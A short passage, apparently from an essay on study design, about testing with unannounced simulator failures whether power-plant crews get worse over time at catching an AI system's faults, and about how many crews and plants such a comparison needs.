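To find that out, a plant could add an unannounced failure to crews' existing simulator training. A crew that misses a drifting sensor in March will be on its guard in April, so the plant should randomly assign crews to face their first unannounced failure either early or late, rather than compare the same crew before and after.

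One plant has too few crews to show whether crews get worse at catching the AI's failures the longer they work with it. Suppose all four crews tested after a month catch the failure, but only two of the four tested after a year do. If time in service made no difference and six of the eight crews caught the failure, chance would still produce a gap at least that large 43% of the time. Twenty plants with the same AI and eight crews each could together compare 80 crews tested after a month with 80 tested after a year. They would have to use the same scenarios and record which version of the AI each crew had worked with, because an update during the year could also explain a decline.
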